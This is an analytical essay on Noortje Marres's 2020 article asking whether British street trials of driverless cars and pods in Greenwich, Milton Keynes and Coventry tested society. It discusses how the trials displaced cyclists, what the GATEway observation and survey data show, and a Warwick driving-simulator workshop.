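# Noortje Marres on whether street trials of driverless cars test society

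## The article's question and the debates behind it

Noortje Marres is a sociologist and professor of science, technology and society at the University of Warwick. Between February 2016 and November 2018, she and her colleagues attended trials of driverless cars and pods on public streets and paths in London, Milton Keynes and Coventry. In *Co-existence or displacement* (2020), an article in the British Journal of Sociology, Marres asks whether such trials test society or only machines. She argues that the trials engineers had designed did not test society, but that redesigned ones might.

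Marres calls driverless cars "intelligent vehicles", the engineers' term, because it draws attention to how a vehicle responds to others on the road. The press prefers "driverless cars" and the British government "connected and autonomous vehicles". A street trial tests such a vehicle on a road, path or square that the public normally uses. The UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) funded the trials she studied. Engineers who measure how soon a pod brakes for a pedestrian are testing a machine. They would be testing society, in Marres's sense, if they also examined whether the pedestrian, a cyclist and the pod's passenger could go on sharing the path, and what each had to give up to do so.

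The question arises because the organisers made social claims for the trials. In its 2015 code of practice, the Department for Transport expected manufacturers to do much of their testing in laboratories and on closed tracks before moving to the "real world", where vehicles would meet many kinds of situations. Simon Tong, lead engineer of the trial in Greenwich, London, told the Financial Times in 2017 that driverless vehicles were to "learn how to get along with city transport". Sociologists had been arguing since the 1980s that machines could not do this, so if Tong was right, much of their criticism was out of date.

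The article belongs to a special issue on testing that Marres edited with the sociologist David Stark. In the lead essay, Marres and Stark (2020), in *Put to the Test*, make a bolder claim than Marres does about the vehicles. Tests once took place inside social settings, they argue, whereas engineers now deliberately modify those settings and so test social life itself. The two texts are easier to reconcile than they look. Marres and Stark want sociologists to study a test by what it generates, whether or not anyone intended it. In the article Marres also looks at the test protocol: the rules that fix what a trial tests, who takes part, what the organisers record and what counts as a result. A trial can have no social question in its protocol and still change a street. (When Marres (2025), in *Do automated vehicle trials test society?*, came back to the problem, she answered with "a firm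 no and yes".)

### The social deficit

Marres uses "social deficit" to name an old charge that AI and the tests of it leave out social life. One of her sources is Steve Woolgar, whom she quotes as claiming that AI research "lacks a social theory". The quotation doesn't show that Woolgar was also questioning his own discipline. In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985), he surveyed discussions of AI and of "expert systems", programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, and found a narrow idea of what sociologists are competent to study and a good deal of rhetoric about progress. He then suggested that sociologists treat AI as an occasion to re-examine their central axiom, that there is something distinctively "social" about human behaviour.

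Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, worked the charge out in detail. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman 1985), the doctoral thesis that her 1987 book grew out of, contrasts two accounts of purposeful action. Cognitive scientists, who study the mind as a processor of information, supposed that a person forms a plan and carries it out, and that other people understand the person by recognising the plan. Suchman held that people respond as they go to what others do and to circumstances they could not have foreseen. In her view, a plan is a vague guide before the action or a tidied-up account after it. She borrows an illustration from navigation, in which a European navigator charts a course and works to stay on it, while a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets out with only a destination and steers by wind, waves, tide and clouds. The Trukese navigator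 can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his route. Suchman argues that all action, even when planned, is fundamentally like his.

Suchman's case study was a large photocopier with a computerised help system, which its designers had built on the planning view. She used conversation analysis, a method for studying how people make themselves understood and repair misunderstandings when they talk, to examine how users and the machine interacted. Two people working together have access to the same situation and can notice and correct differences in how they understand it. The copier's designers had replaced the user's situation with a representation of it. The machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances was therefore, in her words, "a central design resource, and a fundamental limitation".

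This also applies on the street. Two people who meet at a narrow gap settle who goes first by slowing, glancing and stepping aside, and neither needs a plan to do so. A vehicle that only predicts the other party's path takes no part in settling who goes first.

Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, counts Suchman's book as a landmark among "principled" challenges to the assumptions of AI and cognitive science. The challenge is principled because it holds that people and machines are not reducible to one another in the way cognitive scientists assumed, a problem that faster chips would not solve. Marres distinguishes this sociological argument from philosophical ones such as John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment meant to show that computers lack subjective features of mind. The sociologists were concerned with what goes on between people and machines, at work or in conversation, and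 a machine could fail there whatever one thinks about its inner life.

### What a test is a test of

Trevor Pinch, a sociologist of technology, made a similar complaint about testing in 1993. He set out to disprove the common belief that test data give access to "a purely technical realm". An engineer who projects from a test to later use must assume that the two are alike enough for the result to carry over. Pinch pointed out that this assumption covers people as well. Manufacturers cannot be sure that users will manage what a new machine requires of them, so a trial of the machine is also a trial of its users. *The User Paradox in Technology Testing* (Hetland, 2011) quotes Pinch describing the issue as "the projection from test to actual use of the user".

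Developers nevertheless have reasons to keep the user's part small. A system with interchangeable parts runs best when the people in it behave predictably, and Pinch observed that its makers would like to have "the potentially capricious user black boxed", that is, treated as a component whose inner workings nobody needs to examine. Hetland, who followed experiments with new technology in Norway for nearly thirty years, describes it as a paradox that nobody can run the test without users, yet what they contribute often goes unnoticed. A pedestrian who steps in front of a pod to see whether it will stop is a capricious user of this kind, and an organiser who wants a clean run has good reason to put up a fence.

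Sociologists also overlooked the people whom tests displace. Marres and Stark return to Donald MacKenzie's 1989 study of American ballistic missile tests, which asked why people accept most test results as fact and found the answer in conventions shared by accredited experts. His article opens with Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands. The Pentagon had removed the inhabitants, who were living crowded together on a tiny piece of land nearby without a reliable water supply. The islanders play no part, however, in MacKenzie's analysis of the social side of testing. Marres and Stark do not criticize him for this, since he needed a hard case, as far as possible from everyday life, to show that even there results rest on agreement. But if "social" means agreement among experts, then the sociology of a test leaves out displacement, which Marres names in the title of her article.

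Harry Collins took a more hopeful view of what engineers' experiments could show. In *Artificial Experts*, first published in 1990, Collins treated the AI experiment as "an empirical test of deep theses in the philosophy of the social sciences". One such thesis is that acquiring knowledge requires taking part in a community. If a program that had never belonged to a community could do everything a member can, that thesis would be in doubt. If the program failed, its failures would indicate what membership supplies. Collins expected failures, because nobody can write down in symbols all that a community knows. In a later lecture, Collins still maintains that computers will not mimic human performance until they are embedded in social life. By 2018, however, Collins accepted that deep learning systems partly meet this need, because they keep up with some changes in social behaviour through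 the internet.

In *Aramis*, his book about an automated transit project in France, Bruno Latour described technology as sociology "by other means". In his view, engineers who design a transport system are already doing a sociologist's work, because they have to decide who will travel with whom and on what terms.

Marres accepts neither side. She objects to the deficit thesis first because organisers now write interaction, public experience and engagement into their trials, so one can no longer assume that they disregard social life. Her second objection is that a sociologist who assumes in advance that a test excludes society will miss what the test brings out by accident. She also objects that Collins and Latour treated engineers' experiments as relevant to social questions without any change to the protocol. Engineers and sociologists both use the word "interaction", but their methods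 differ. For the engineer it can mean that the vehicle detects a body and avoids it, while for Marres it includes two parties adjusting to each other. Any equivalence between the disciplines has to be, as she puts it, "hard won". The remaining deficit is then a fault of method that somebody could correct by rewriting the protocol.

This position is reasonable, but the two camps were never as far apart as it implies. Suchman had already proposed viewing an artifact as "a test on the limits of the underlying conception" of human activity, which is very close to Collins's view. Collins agreed that machines lacked what social membership gives. Marres changes the remedy but keeps most of the deficit charge, since she concludes that the British trials left social life out.

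### From road to laboratory, and back?

Carmakers tested cars among the public long before driverless cars. Paul Leonardi, an organisation scholar who did long fieldwork inside car companies, traced the history of automotive crash testing in *From Road to Lab to Math* (2010). In the early twentieth century manufacturers tested on the open road. They later moved indoors, to controlled crashes with plastic dummies on a test track, and by the start of the twenty-first century they relied increasingly on computer simulation. Each step gave engineers more control over conditions and moved testing further from other people.

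Street trials appear to reverse this history, and Marres suggests that they "arguably" take testing beyond it. She is right to hedge, because the object of the test has changed along with its place, and the older sites are still in use. A crash test establishes what happens to a body when a car hits something, and a laboratory can reproduce the relevant physics. Street trials are supposed to establish how a vehicle fares among people who may do unexpected things, which is much harder to simulate. The 2015 code of practice treats the street as a further stage after laboratory and track, and Marres did her own experiment in a driving simulator.

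### Experiments in society

Several scholars have tried to say what kind of test this new stage is. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues (2017) describe the introduction of a technology as a social experiment, because people learn its effects on society, the moral issues it raises and the best way to embed it only gradually, once it is in use. Their example is Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which the company released early, openly called experimental and could improve from drivers' experience. On this account, one would expect a street trial to reveal effects that nobody had specified beforehand and its organisers to watch for them, so a trial that recorded only braking distances and passenger ratings would be a poor social experiment.

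Brice Laurent and Manuel Tironi (2015) draw attention to who takes part in trials. They studied smart vehicle trials in Saint-Denis, near Paris, and contrasted them with an older industrial model in which French car makers built complete systems in-house. In the newer model, which they call "experimental innovation", companies form partnerships with public bodies and other organisations, and each partner's place in the transport system can change.

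In *Testing future societies?* (2019), Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer write of tests "on and in society" at test beds and living labs, sites where organisers try out new technology under real-world conditions. Organisers enrol a more or less well-defined population as subjects. In a conference abstract, Engels and colleagues add that such sites test and demonstrate future social orders and forms of governance as much as technologies. If so, a street trial should be a small working model of a future town, with its own rules about who may use which path. Marres objects that test-bed designers commonly treat society as a "model community" to demonstrate and promote, which she finds rather unexperimental. Organisers will learn little about how people live together from a demonstration they cannot allow to fail.

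In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Jack Stilgoe, who works on science and technology policy at University College London, asks who does the learning. He distinguishes machine learning, in which software extracts its own rules from large quantities of data, from social learning, in which a society and its institutions make sense of something new. He too discusses Autopilot, but more critically than van de Poel and colleagues do. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, when his Tesla, on Autopilot and travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, hit the trailer of a white truck crossing the highway. The crash came to light only in late June, when Tesla published a blog post describing Autopilot as "in a public beta phase". Stilgoe argues that innovators who respond to such events by insisting on more autonomy and better algorithms are engaged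 in a "privatization of learning", in which the firm improves its product while regulators and the public find out little. He contrasts this with air travel, which the sociologist Charles Perrow considered unusually able to pursue safety because so many of those involved learn from its failures.

On Stilgoe's account, a street trial will produce lopsided results. Machine learning needs a tightly defined task, so engineers will collect data on obstacles and routes, but not on whether residents want pods on the path at all. Residents, in turn, will learn from the trial only what the organisers disclose. Data sharing is one of his main remedies, and the government had some leverage to insist on it because the British trials, unlike Autopilot, were publicly funded.

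## What happened on the streets of London, Milton Keynes and Coventry, 2016–2018

Companies faced few legal obstacles to testing driverless vehicles on British streets in 2016. The Department for Transport had reviewed the law in February 2015 and found that they could do this if a test driver was present and took responsibility, and if they obeyed traffic law. Its code of practice, *The pathway to driverless cars*, published that July, was advisory. The department made the case for "real world" tests and told organisers to keep the risk to the minimum practicable and pay particular attention to vulnerable road users, including pedestrians and cyclists. Ian Forbes, the head of CCAV, told the House of Lords that testing should also happen in public because people needed to experience the technology.

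Two publicly funded projects ran the trials that Marres studied. GATEway (Greenwich Automated Transport Environment) was an £8 million project under the transport research company TRL. Its engineer, Simon Tong, wanted vehicles to "learn how to get along with city transport". UK Autodrive, a consortium that included Jaguar Land Rover, worked in Milton Keynes and Coventry. It planned to test connected traffic lights and emergency braking alerts, among other things, but "most importantly" it wanted to investigate how self-driving vehicles interact with other road users.

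In *This is Just the Beginning*, the GATEway project's closing report, the organisers claim a "primary focus on people" and "valuable sociological insight". Their objectives also include putting "UK PLC" at the forefront of a global market and encouraging inward investment. Organisers can pursue both aims, but those seeking investment have a reason to avoid failing in public.

Marres read the projects' public documents and, with colleagues, attended trials and visited test sites as a participant observer, taking part in events while keeping notes on them. Besides the three cities, she visited the Horiba Mira test ground in Nuneaton, where she rode along in a demonstration of a warning system for emergency vehicles. She also went to industry conferences, where organisers explained their decisions, and drew on a local newspaper's video, readers' comments and tweets. She and a collaborator tried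 to sign up for the Greenwich trial, but nobody replied. These methods are better suited to finding out what kinds of things happen at a trial than how often they happen. She doesn't report how many visits she made or how many encounters she observed.

### Coventry and Milton Keynes

In a promotional video for the Coventry trials, a Jaguar Land Rover engineer called driving in a city "the ultimate test", because until then the company had always controlled the environment. In November 2017 the organisers kept some of that control in the city. A video from the Coventry Telegraph shows test vehicles leaving a car park, driving along a fenced-off stretch of road and going back in. One viewer commented that it had taken people "every 10 seconds" to stop anyone crossing, and concluded that the cars couldn't cope with someone stepping out. Marres's account of the scene contains no other evidence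 that people were guarding the road.

Another viewer complained that they had not heard about the trial. The organisers had imposed a media embargo until the tests were over, as they also did in Milton Keynes in October 2016 and October 2018. This meant that residents could not object beforehand or plan another way to get to work, though an embargo can have an innocent purpose, since it is hard to observe ordinary traffic when a crowd of sightseers has gathered.

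In Milton Keynes the vehicles included small passenger pods, which ran on pedestrian paths where cycling was not allowed. Marres does not make clear whether the ban came in with the pods or was there already, and only a new ban would count as displacement. When somebody raised the cycling ban at a conference, a city councillor replied that the law did not allow passenger-carrying pods on pedestrian paths either, so the council would need to change the regulation and turn such paths into roads. That would be a larger change than anything the marshals did on the day, and it would outlast the trial.

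Marres came across one of the pods herself in October 2018. A marshal in a high-visibility jacket asked her, politely but firmly, to get out of its way. When she asked whether the vehicle wasn't supposed to detect pedestrians, the marshal explained that this ride was part of a public demonstration and that notable guests were inside. Two years earlier, a Twitter user had reported having to "drive out of the way" of an autonomous car on a Milton Keynes pavement.

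### The Greenwich riverside

GATEway's pods ran on the Thames Path, along the edge of the Greenwich Peninsula. At a conference in November 2016, the organisers said they had added "a distinct path for the shuttle", with a pod logo on the ground and a better surface, so that pedestrians would expect a pod. Marres also describes an extensive CCTV system and a high blue fence that looked permanent, between the shuttle path and the conference centre. She adds that the shuttle apparently would not run when there were too many people.

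The organisers describe the trial differently. In *Trial 1*, TRL's report on four weeks of public rides that March, Fernández-Medina, Delmonte and colleagues (2018) write that the setting was "natural" and that footfall "was not controlled or limited in any way". Both accounts could be true if staff held back the pods but did not restrict pedestrians, in which case the results would leave out the most crowded encounters.

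Marres relies on one report, published in the magazine Engineering and Technology in July 2017, as evidence that the trials displaced other street users. According to the magazine, cyclists were "horrified" when the GATEway shuttle took over a dedicated riverside bike lane, and a group called the Pedestrian Liberation Front was considering a formal complaint that driverless delivery vans in Woolwich, a few miles down the river, were taking over streets previously marked as pedestrian-friendly. Marres doesn't measure how many people either trial displaced, and a complaint that a group is only considering is weak evidence.

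Greenwich Wire (2015), a local news site, had reported in February 2015 that the trial had taken over a stretch of cycle path near the cable car. Signs told riders to share the footpath with pedestrians. Somebody had scrubbed out the cycle markings and painted "SHUTTLE" in their place, without consultation and with only a tiny notice on a lamp post. Two months earlier, the council's newspaper had claimed that the trials would not take place on public roads. In March 2018, TaxiPoint's *Driveless pods now operational and using cycle lanes in Greenwich* (2018) described pods in the cycle lane on Olympian Way, on the same peninsula. These two reports show that the 2017 complaint was not about an isolated incident, but they do not establish that cyclists lost the lane for the whole three years.

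GATEway's own researchers confirm the change. Hulse, Xie and Galea (2018), in *Perceptions of, and behaviours around, driverless vehicles*, note that the space had previously belonged to pedestrians and cyclists, and that cyclists had had the inside lane. During the trial, markings on most of the route directed walkers and cyclists into one lane and left the other for the pods. Nobody had to obey the markings, and the cyclists whom the researchers saw at the crossing point were riding in the pod lane. So the organisers had displaced cyclists in paint, and some cyclists took no notice. (The same researchers mention tall hoarding around a construction site along part of the path, so not every barrier that walkers met there was GATEway's doing.)

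### What GATEway measured

Hulse and colleagues at the University of Greenwich also recorded who gave way to whom. Two inconspicuously dressed observers stood by the path with a paper checklist on weekdays, usually between noon and two. At a narrow stretch near the pier, where pods and people had to share a single lane, they first watched 238 people use the lane with no pod nearby, and 55% walked, jogged or rode in the middle or spread across it. They then watched 264 people pass a pod or be passed by one. Among the 239 whose position they recorded, 93% kept to a side or moved to one, including all 23 cyclists. The proportion on the more open, river side was 81%, compared with 32% without pods. There were no collisions, and the researchers conclude that small driverless vehicles and pedestrians "may be able to safely intermix".

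Marres mentions this study but doesn't discuss its results, which is a pity, because they bear on her question better than the magazine report does. Driverless vehicles can share a path safely with pedestrians and still displace them, if there are no collisions because everyone on foot has learned to walk at the edge. At Greenwich, walkers seem to have made most of the adjustment.

The 93% figure should be read cautiously, since it includes people who were already at the side. The pods also adjusted to pedestrians, slowing down behind anyone who stayed put and eventually sounding the horn briefly and lightly. People step aside for ordinary cars too. Hulse and colleagues cite an earlier British study in which 72% of pedestrians gave way to conventional traffic in a shared space. They infer that people still perceive motor vehicles as dominant even in spaces designed to reduce that dominance.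 This suggests that walkers gave way to the pods because they were motor vehicles, and that the absence of a driver had little to do with it.

One young man, alone, stayed in the middle of the lane while a pod crawled behind him. He blocked it when it tried to pass, then made a hostile gesture, shouted at it and moved slightly to the right. The observers, who were trying not to attract attention, recorded what he did but not what he objected to.

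The project's surveys reached few people like him. About 320 members of the public rode in the four pods, and 118 of them answered the questionnaire from Fernández-Medina and colleagues. Of the respondents, 86% had felt safe and 73% were satisfied with the journey. The organisers had wanted a service that anyone could walk up to, and they were particularly pleased that 58% had "just turned up". But that figure includes people who had heard of the trial and came on purpose. Of all respondents, 39% were in North Greenwich solely to take part, and only 3% lived there. A quarter had a professional interest in driverless vehicles.

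The university ran its own survey during the trial, with 65 respondents: 57 passengers, seven pedestrians and one cyclist. Of these, 84% were positive or conditionally positive about driverless vehicles on public roads, compared with 43% of a sample of 916 surveyed before the trial. Hulse and colleagues suggest that seeing or riding in a pod may have removed some concerns. But the two samples were different people, most of the 65 had chosen to ride, and 55% said their view had been favourable beforehand and hadn't changed. The conditions people attached to their support are more informative. Before the trial, they mostly asked for thorough safety testing. Afterwards, respondents at Greenwich did raise the question of co-existence in their written comments. Their main worry was that vehicles would come to dominate shared spaces, and one wrote that this "must not happen at the expense of walking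 and cycling".

To reach people who never got into a pod, the company Commonplace also set up two online "sentiment maps", on which people who lived, worked or spent time in the area could leave comments. According to the GATEway project, people were asked on the first map how helpful driverless vehicles would be. That is a question about a service, and a cyclist who has lost a lane might prefer to be asked about that loss. In Woolwich, GATEway and the online grocer Ocado tried out a delivery vehicle. The headline figure of 96% for a positive experience comes from Ocado customers who had collected their shopping from it, and excludes the pedestrians who might have complained.

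Passengers also described an incident between two pods that involved no member of the public. The pods met head to head, neither gave way, and somebody had to move one manually. Another passenger said the steward on board had taken control several times to avoid stationary objects, not people.

The pods were not free to learn from such meetings either. TRL's ethics panel had asked whether the software might pick up new behaviour during the trial, and Fusion Processing, which supplied it, answered that the vehicles would not be allowed to learn anything outside preset limits. This was surely the right answer for safety, but it meant that in March 2018 it was mainly the engineers who learned, using what they saw to tune the vehicles' performance.

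Whether the project also produced what Stilgoe calls social learning is a separate question. Declan McDowell-Naylor, a political scientist, followed GATEway and CCAV for more than two years and interviewed project members and officials. In his doctoral thesis, *The Participatory, Communicative, and Organisational Dimensions of Public-Making* (2018), which Stilgoe examined, he argues that the project's public engagement had a "highly managed and instrumental function". It produced knowledge about the public that could advance a strategy the government already had. One organiser told him "we don't want any dramas", because a drama would mean that something had probably gone wrong. *Driverless shuttle test set for London shared-use cycle path*, published by road.cc, reports that Oxbotica, an Oxford company that tested pods on the path for GATEway, similarly wanted to "gain acceptance from members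 of the public". A team seeking acceptance will treat a refusal as a setback, even though it would be a result in a test of society.

McDowell-Naylor's work, based on far longer observation than Marres's, supports her, but only on Greenwich. The evidence for Coventry and Milton Keynes is mostly Marres's own account and a few comments on social media.

### Don't prototypes need fences?

People who have worked with prototypes are likely to object that it would have been irresponsible to remove the stewards and marshals so that a sociologist could observe an unmanaged encounter. The vehicles were early models, and passengers reported that the vehicles scraped street furniture. The code of practice called for as little risk as practicable. In the same month as the Greenwich rides, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

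Marres grants much of this, writing that many of the limits "make sense from a technical point of view" because the machine is still learning. Her remaining criticism is partly about the claims that organisers made. When marshals clear the way, a smooth run is evidence about the vehicle and its marshals together, so it cannot show that the vehicle can share a street. An organiser who described the trial as a supervised test of steering and braking would avoid this criticism, but would also have to give up the talk of getting along.

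Safety also doesn't explain some of what happened. The marshal in Milton Keynes said Marres had to move because of the guests, and Greenwich council could have consulted cyclists before the markings changed without making the pods more dangerous. Safety also didn't prevent anyone from recording the effects on other people. GATEway's observers could only count those who still came to the path, so their figures omit any cyclist who had switched to the main road. Counting riders before and after the markings changed would have cost little and put nobody at risk.

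The objection is partly right, because restrictions around a prototype may disappear once it improves, and fieldwork that ended in 2018 cannot show whether these would have. The councillor's plan to turn paths into roads suggests that some restrictions might have stayed, though it was only a plan.

The government has since asked organisers for somewhat more. In the *Code of Practice* that replaced the 2015 version, last updated in November 2023, it advises them to "understand and explain the implications for other road users" and to develop ways to mitigate them. It gives this advice under "Public communications", as one of the benefits of a public relations strategy.

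## The 2020 argument and the simulator experiment

Marres argues that whether vehicles and people get along on the road depends on both. The organisers of the British trials talked about vehicles getting along with people, but they tested this as a skill that a vehicle has by itself, like braking. They left out what Marres calls "relational capacities", the abilities of people and machines to adjust to one another.

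Marres quotes a Financial Times reporter who begins with how autonomous vehicles "will fit into city streets" and, two sentences later, discusses how well the Greenwich pods can navigate around "non-mechanised obstacles", which would include pedestrians. A vehicle can avoid an obstacle without any give and take. But the phrase is a journalist's, so it is weak evidence of how the engineers designed their tests.

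### The emergency-vehicle warning

Better evidence comes from a conversation in a test car at the Horiba Mira ground, where UK Autodrive was demonstrating "connected" cars, which receive signals from other vehicles or the roadside. The Engineer's *Autonomous and connected cars get set for UK road trials* describes their Emergency Vehicle Warning, which tells drivers that an emergency vehicle is approaching and shows its direction. The aim was to reduce congestion and get the crew to its destination sooner. Jaguar Land Rover worked on a similar system in another project. It would warn the driver long before anyone could see the lights or hear the siren, according to Business Motoring's *Jaguar Land Rover testing clever technology in live traffic*.

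The driver first explained a blind-spot system, which covered "no bikes, no horses, and no pedestrians". Marres, who was a passenger, then brought up the emergency warning. She said that making space for a fire engine takes coordination, which is hard when nobody knows who has received the signal. The driver paused for a few seconds, then replied that they assumed the system would be mandatory for all cars. Another passenger asked whether the crew had to do anything to send the signal, and learned that the fire engine would have a switch for it.

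Her field note doesn't spell out what could go wrong, but it is easy to imagine road users getting in each other's way even though each acts sensibly on what they know. People who hear a siren can usually assume that others nearby hear it too, whereas a dashboard warning reaches only the car that receives it. Suppose a driver who has received one slows down and pulls in to the left before the siren is audible. The driver behind, who has no such system, sees a car slowing for no apparent reason and may overtake into the space that the first driver has just cleared. A cyclist near the kerb finds a car closing in.

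Making the system mandatory would eventually give all drivers the warning, though older cars without it would remain on the road for years. The cyclist would still have no dashboard to show the warning. Even if every driver received it, they would have to work out among themselves who moves where. The reply treats coordination as getting the message to each car, and Marres thinks the design of the test encouraged people to see it that way. The other connected features that HORIBA MIRA lists, a collision warning at junctions and a display of road-sign information, also send messages to individual drivers.

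The problem persists with a later warning system, which the carmaker Škoda has adopted and South East Coast Ambulance Service describes in *Major milestone for life saving technology*. Each additional connected vehicle makes it more likely that drivers will get an early warning, so while the network is growing, drivers with and without warnings will share the road.

Marres nevertheless relies heavily on one remark by one demonstrator. The siren still sounds, so a driver without the system hears as much as before. People who know how traffic reacts to a siren also had some say in the project. South Central Ambulance Service's *SCAS joins UK’s largest autonomous and connected vehicle project* (2018) credits the service's managers with "suggestions, challenges and commitment" during the planning of the Milton Keynes trial, and they may have raised the same question. The question would have been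 easy to investigate on the test track, by giving half the drivers the warning and watching how all of them made room. Marres doesn't propose this, but it would be a test of a relation in her sense, and it would need no new technology.

### What happens to everyone else

The engineers tested the vehicle to improve it. They did not deliberately test pedestrians, cyclists or passengers in this way, although they recorded people's attitudes. Yet the trials changed these people's position too. For example, a cyclist who used to have a lane is now riding in the pod's lane. Marres calls such changes "re-qualification", meaning that people's capacities and their relations to others change. Unlike the changes to the vehicle, these are a by-product of the trials, and nobody is responsible for examining them.

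This contrast does not fully hold in Greenwich, where the university's observers recorded how walkers and cyclists moved when a pod came along. But they were not there to ask whether people minded moving, or who ought to have moved.

For Marres, such an inquiry would have to cover more than what happens when two road users meet, because co-existence also includes what makes each way of travelling possible. Cycling goes with living in the city, close to things. Driving is tied to people's dependence on one another, which is why the publicity for driverless cars features busy mothers, disabled people and the elderly. People who travel in these different ways may have needs that a street cannot meet all at once.

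She therefore makes demands on the vehicle's opponents too. She asks whether pedestrians, cyclists and cycling advocates are "prepared to share the street with others", and whether they can recognise the constraints and dependencies that keep other people in cars. A cyclist who wants the pods off the riverside path might have to consider somebody who cannot walk or cycle along it.

This makes the proposal fairer than a campaign for cyclists would be, but also more awkward, because the two sides don't start as equals when the path belonged to walkers and cyclists before the pods arrived. Marres doesn't say what should follow if they answer no. She does reject the easy solution of making people comply with whatever the machine requires. She writes that this would "conceivably" produce a kind of co-existence, but that an intelligent vehicle should be capable of some mutual adjustment. Anyone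 running a trial who took this seriously would have to count a refusal as a result, and perhaps as a reason to stop.

### A fault of method

Marres treats the social deficit as a fault of method because the protocols left out the relations among road users, and a different protocol might include them. She asks whether a street trial could be used to find out what prevents different road users from sharing the street.

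The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. The fact that one protocol left something out doesn't show that another could include it. A trial lasts a few weeks, whereas people decide over years where to live and whether to own a car. The more broadly Marres defines co-existence, the less of it a test on one path can capture. She seems aware of this, since she writes that turning technology tests into sociological ones would take significant changes to the protocols, "if this is feasible at all".

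In *A constructive role for social science in the development of automated vehicles* (2020), Cohen, Stilgoe and fifteen co-authors, including Marres, argue that social scientists should take part in that development from the start. They wrote the paper after a workshop in London in April 2018. They complain that developers mostly treat social scientists as experts on public opinion, whose job is to help win public acceptance for a technology that others have already chosen.

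Cohen and colleagues criticise the Technology Acceptance Model, which uses how useful and easy to use people find a technology to predict whether they will adopt it. Researchers have traditionally applied the model to employees and the systems they use at work. On the street it leaves out most of the people affected, because they will first encounter an automated vehicle as drivers, cyclists or pedestrians rather than as its passengers. Cohen and colleagues similarly extend the question "how safe is safe enough?" by adding "safe enough for whom?" They also want social scientists to supply concepts that engineers can build into the scenarios they design for.

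They concede that such collaboration takes a lot of effort and that the answer isn't simply more social science. However, they only state their aims and give no worked example of a redesigned trial. Marres and her colleagues at the University of Warwick had already attempted something similar.

### The pilot in the driving simulator

In 2016 the university had a new "driver-in-the-loop" simulator, in which a person sits in a real car surrounded by screens showing a photorealistic road. It reproduced thirty miles of real routes, with surround sound and vehicle motion. Its designers intended it for engineering research, such as checking radar and other sensors. Marres, working with design researchers and vehicle engineers, wanted to know whether it could also help investigate social questions.

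The team began by collecting issues from Twitter. They searched for terms including "driverless", "CAV" and "intelligent vehicle", and kept only tweets from accounts that listed Coventry, Birmingham, Warwick or Warwickshire as their location. This gave them 662 tweets collected between 10 June and 9 September 2016. They coded these by hand, using what Marres calls a "loose interpretative framework", and identified 138 issue terms, including "job creation", "car for the rich", "mobile living room for shopping" and "Brexit bus driverless". Marres says the aim was to list issues, not to give a representative overview of the debate.

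The team turned the terms into maps, and students showed these to people on the Warwick campus and in Coventry city centre. The team hoped people would recognise the issues and elaborate on them. Marres reports mixed results. People were as interested in the maps as in the issues, and wanted to know why the researchers had used Twitter and how they had made the maps.

The simulator session took place at a one-day workshop on 2 December. The University of Warwick's *Surfacing Social Aspects of Driverless Cars with Creative Methods* (2017), the organisers' report, lists sociologists, design researchers, engineers, mobility experts, civil society representatives and policy makers among the participants. In the morning, participants looked at posters, some of them drawn from a collection of about 2.37 million tweets, most of it promotional. They picked out issues and actors and built scenes from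 paper and Playmobil figures. One scene involved an injured giraffe and an emergency vehicle stuck in traffic. Another set the benefits of walking and cycling against the independence that driving gives.

In the afternoon the participants went into the simulator with sticky notes, cardboard figures for people, and cardboard boxes for machines and institutions. The organisers asked them to attach issues to the car and to the stretch of Coventry road on the screen. Somebody put a cardboard old lady in the back seat and stuck a note to the window that described a dashboard with the message "old lady on board" and added the word "stigma". Somebody else fixed a basket for road kill to the front of the car. On other notes, participants asked what the rules would be for new forms of road rage, and whether the car would log every accident and define guilt on the spot. One vehicle engineer said his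 profession needed help with a feature of Coventry he called "city-ness".

### What the pilot could show

Marres doesn't assess the pilot at length, and most of the criticisms that follow are not hers. The team drew out concerns from people who had agreed to spend a day discussing driverless cars, but did not observe anyone who had to live with one. The old lady was a cardboard figure, so the pilot could not show whether a real person in her place would mind the sign. The team also set no standard by which a vehicle, a street or a way of sharing the street could pass or fail, so it is hard to call the exercise a test of society.

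The organisers had also asked participants to bring the morning's issues into the simulator, so the elderly passenger's appearance in the car is not much of a finding. The word "stigma" is more interesting because it refers to an effect the vehicle might have on her. The University of Warwick report calls these emergent social effects, meaning that they arise from dealing with the new technology and did not exist independently of it.

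Another note described a skateboarder who "wants to spook the car but not the old lady". Together, the two notes raise a good research question, which is whether the sign that might embarrass the passenger might also protect her. People who would happily step out in front of an empty pod might leave hers alone. Researchers could run a pod with and without such a sign, count how many people interfere with it, and ask the passengers how they felt about being labelled. The pilot stopped well short of that. The organisers said that drawing inferences from the notes was harder than they had expected, and that they would have needed another day just to review them and decide which issues deserved more work.

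A simpler method might have worked as well. At Greenwich, people who filled in an ordinary questionnaire wrote that driverless vehicles might come to dominate shared spaces, which is closer to Marres's concern than most of the sticky notes. Nobody has shown that the simulator produced questions that a comment box would have missed. The simulator may have been more useful for getting engineers and sociologists to work on the same street for an afternoon, and the remark about "city-ness" suggests that at least one engineer found this worthwhile.

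Marres is mostly careful in her claims. In the abstract, she writes that combining social research with design could help to clarify social issues "and, possibly, test society". In the conclusion, she writes that a test environment may make social relations explorable and "perhaps indeed, test-able". But in the introduction, she says the pilot demonstrated how putting autonomous machines into the street "elicited distinctively social dynamics, such as stigmatization". The pilot did not put any machines into the street, and one participant had only suggested that stigma might occur.

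### Two senses of "test"

In the special issue's lead essay, Marres and Stark claim that engineers now test social life by modifying its settings. This seems to contradict Marres's finding about the trials. Their example is Waze, a navigation app. When a traffic jam is forming, the app routes most drivers around it but sends a few into it to measure how bad it is. Those few become test subjects, possibly without knowing it.

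The British trials only partly support the claim. GATEway's organisers altered a setting by marking out a lane for the pods, but they did so to let the pods run, not to find out what cyclists would do without the lane. Waze, by contrast, measures a jam by sending a driver into it.

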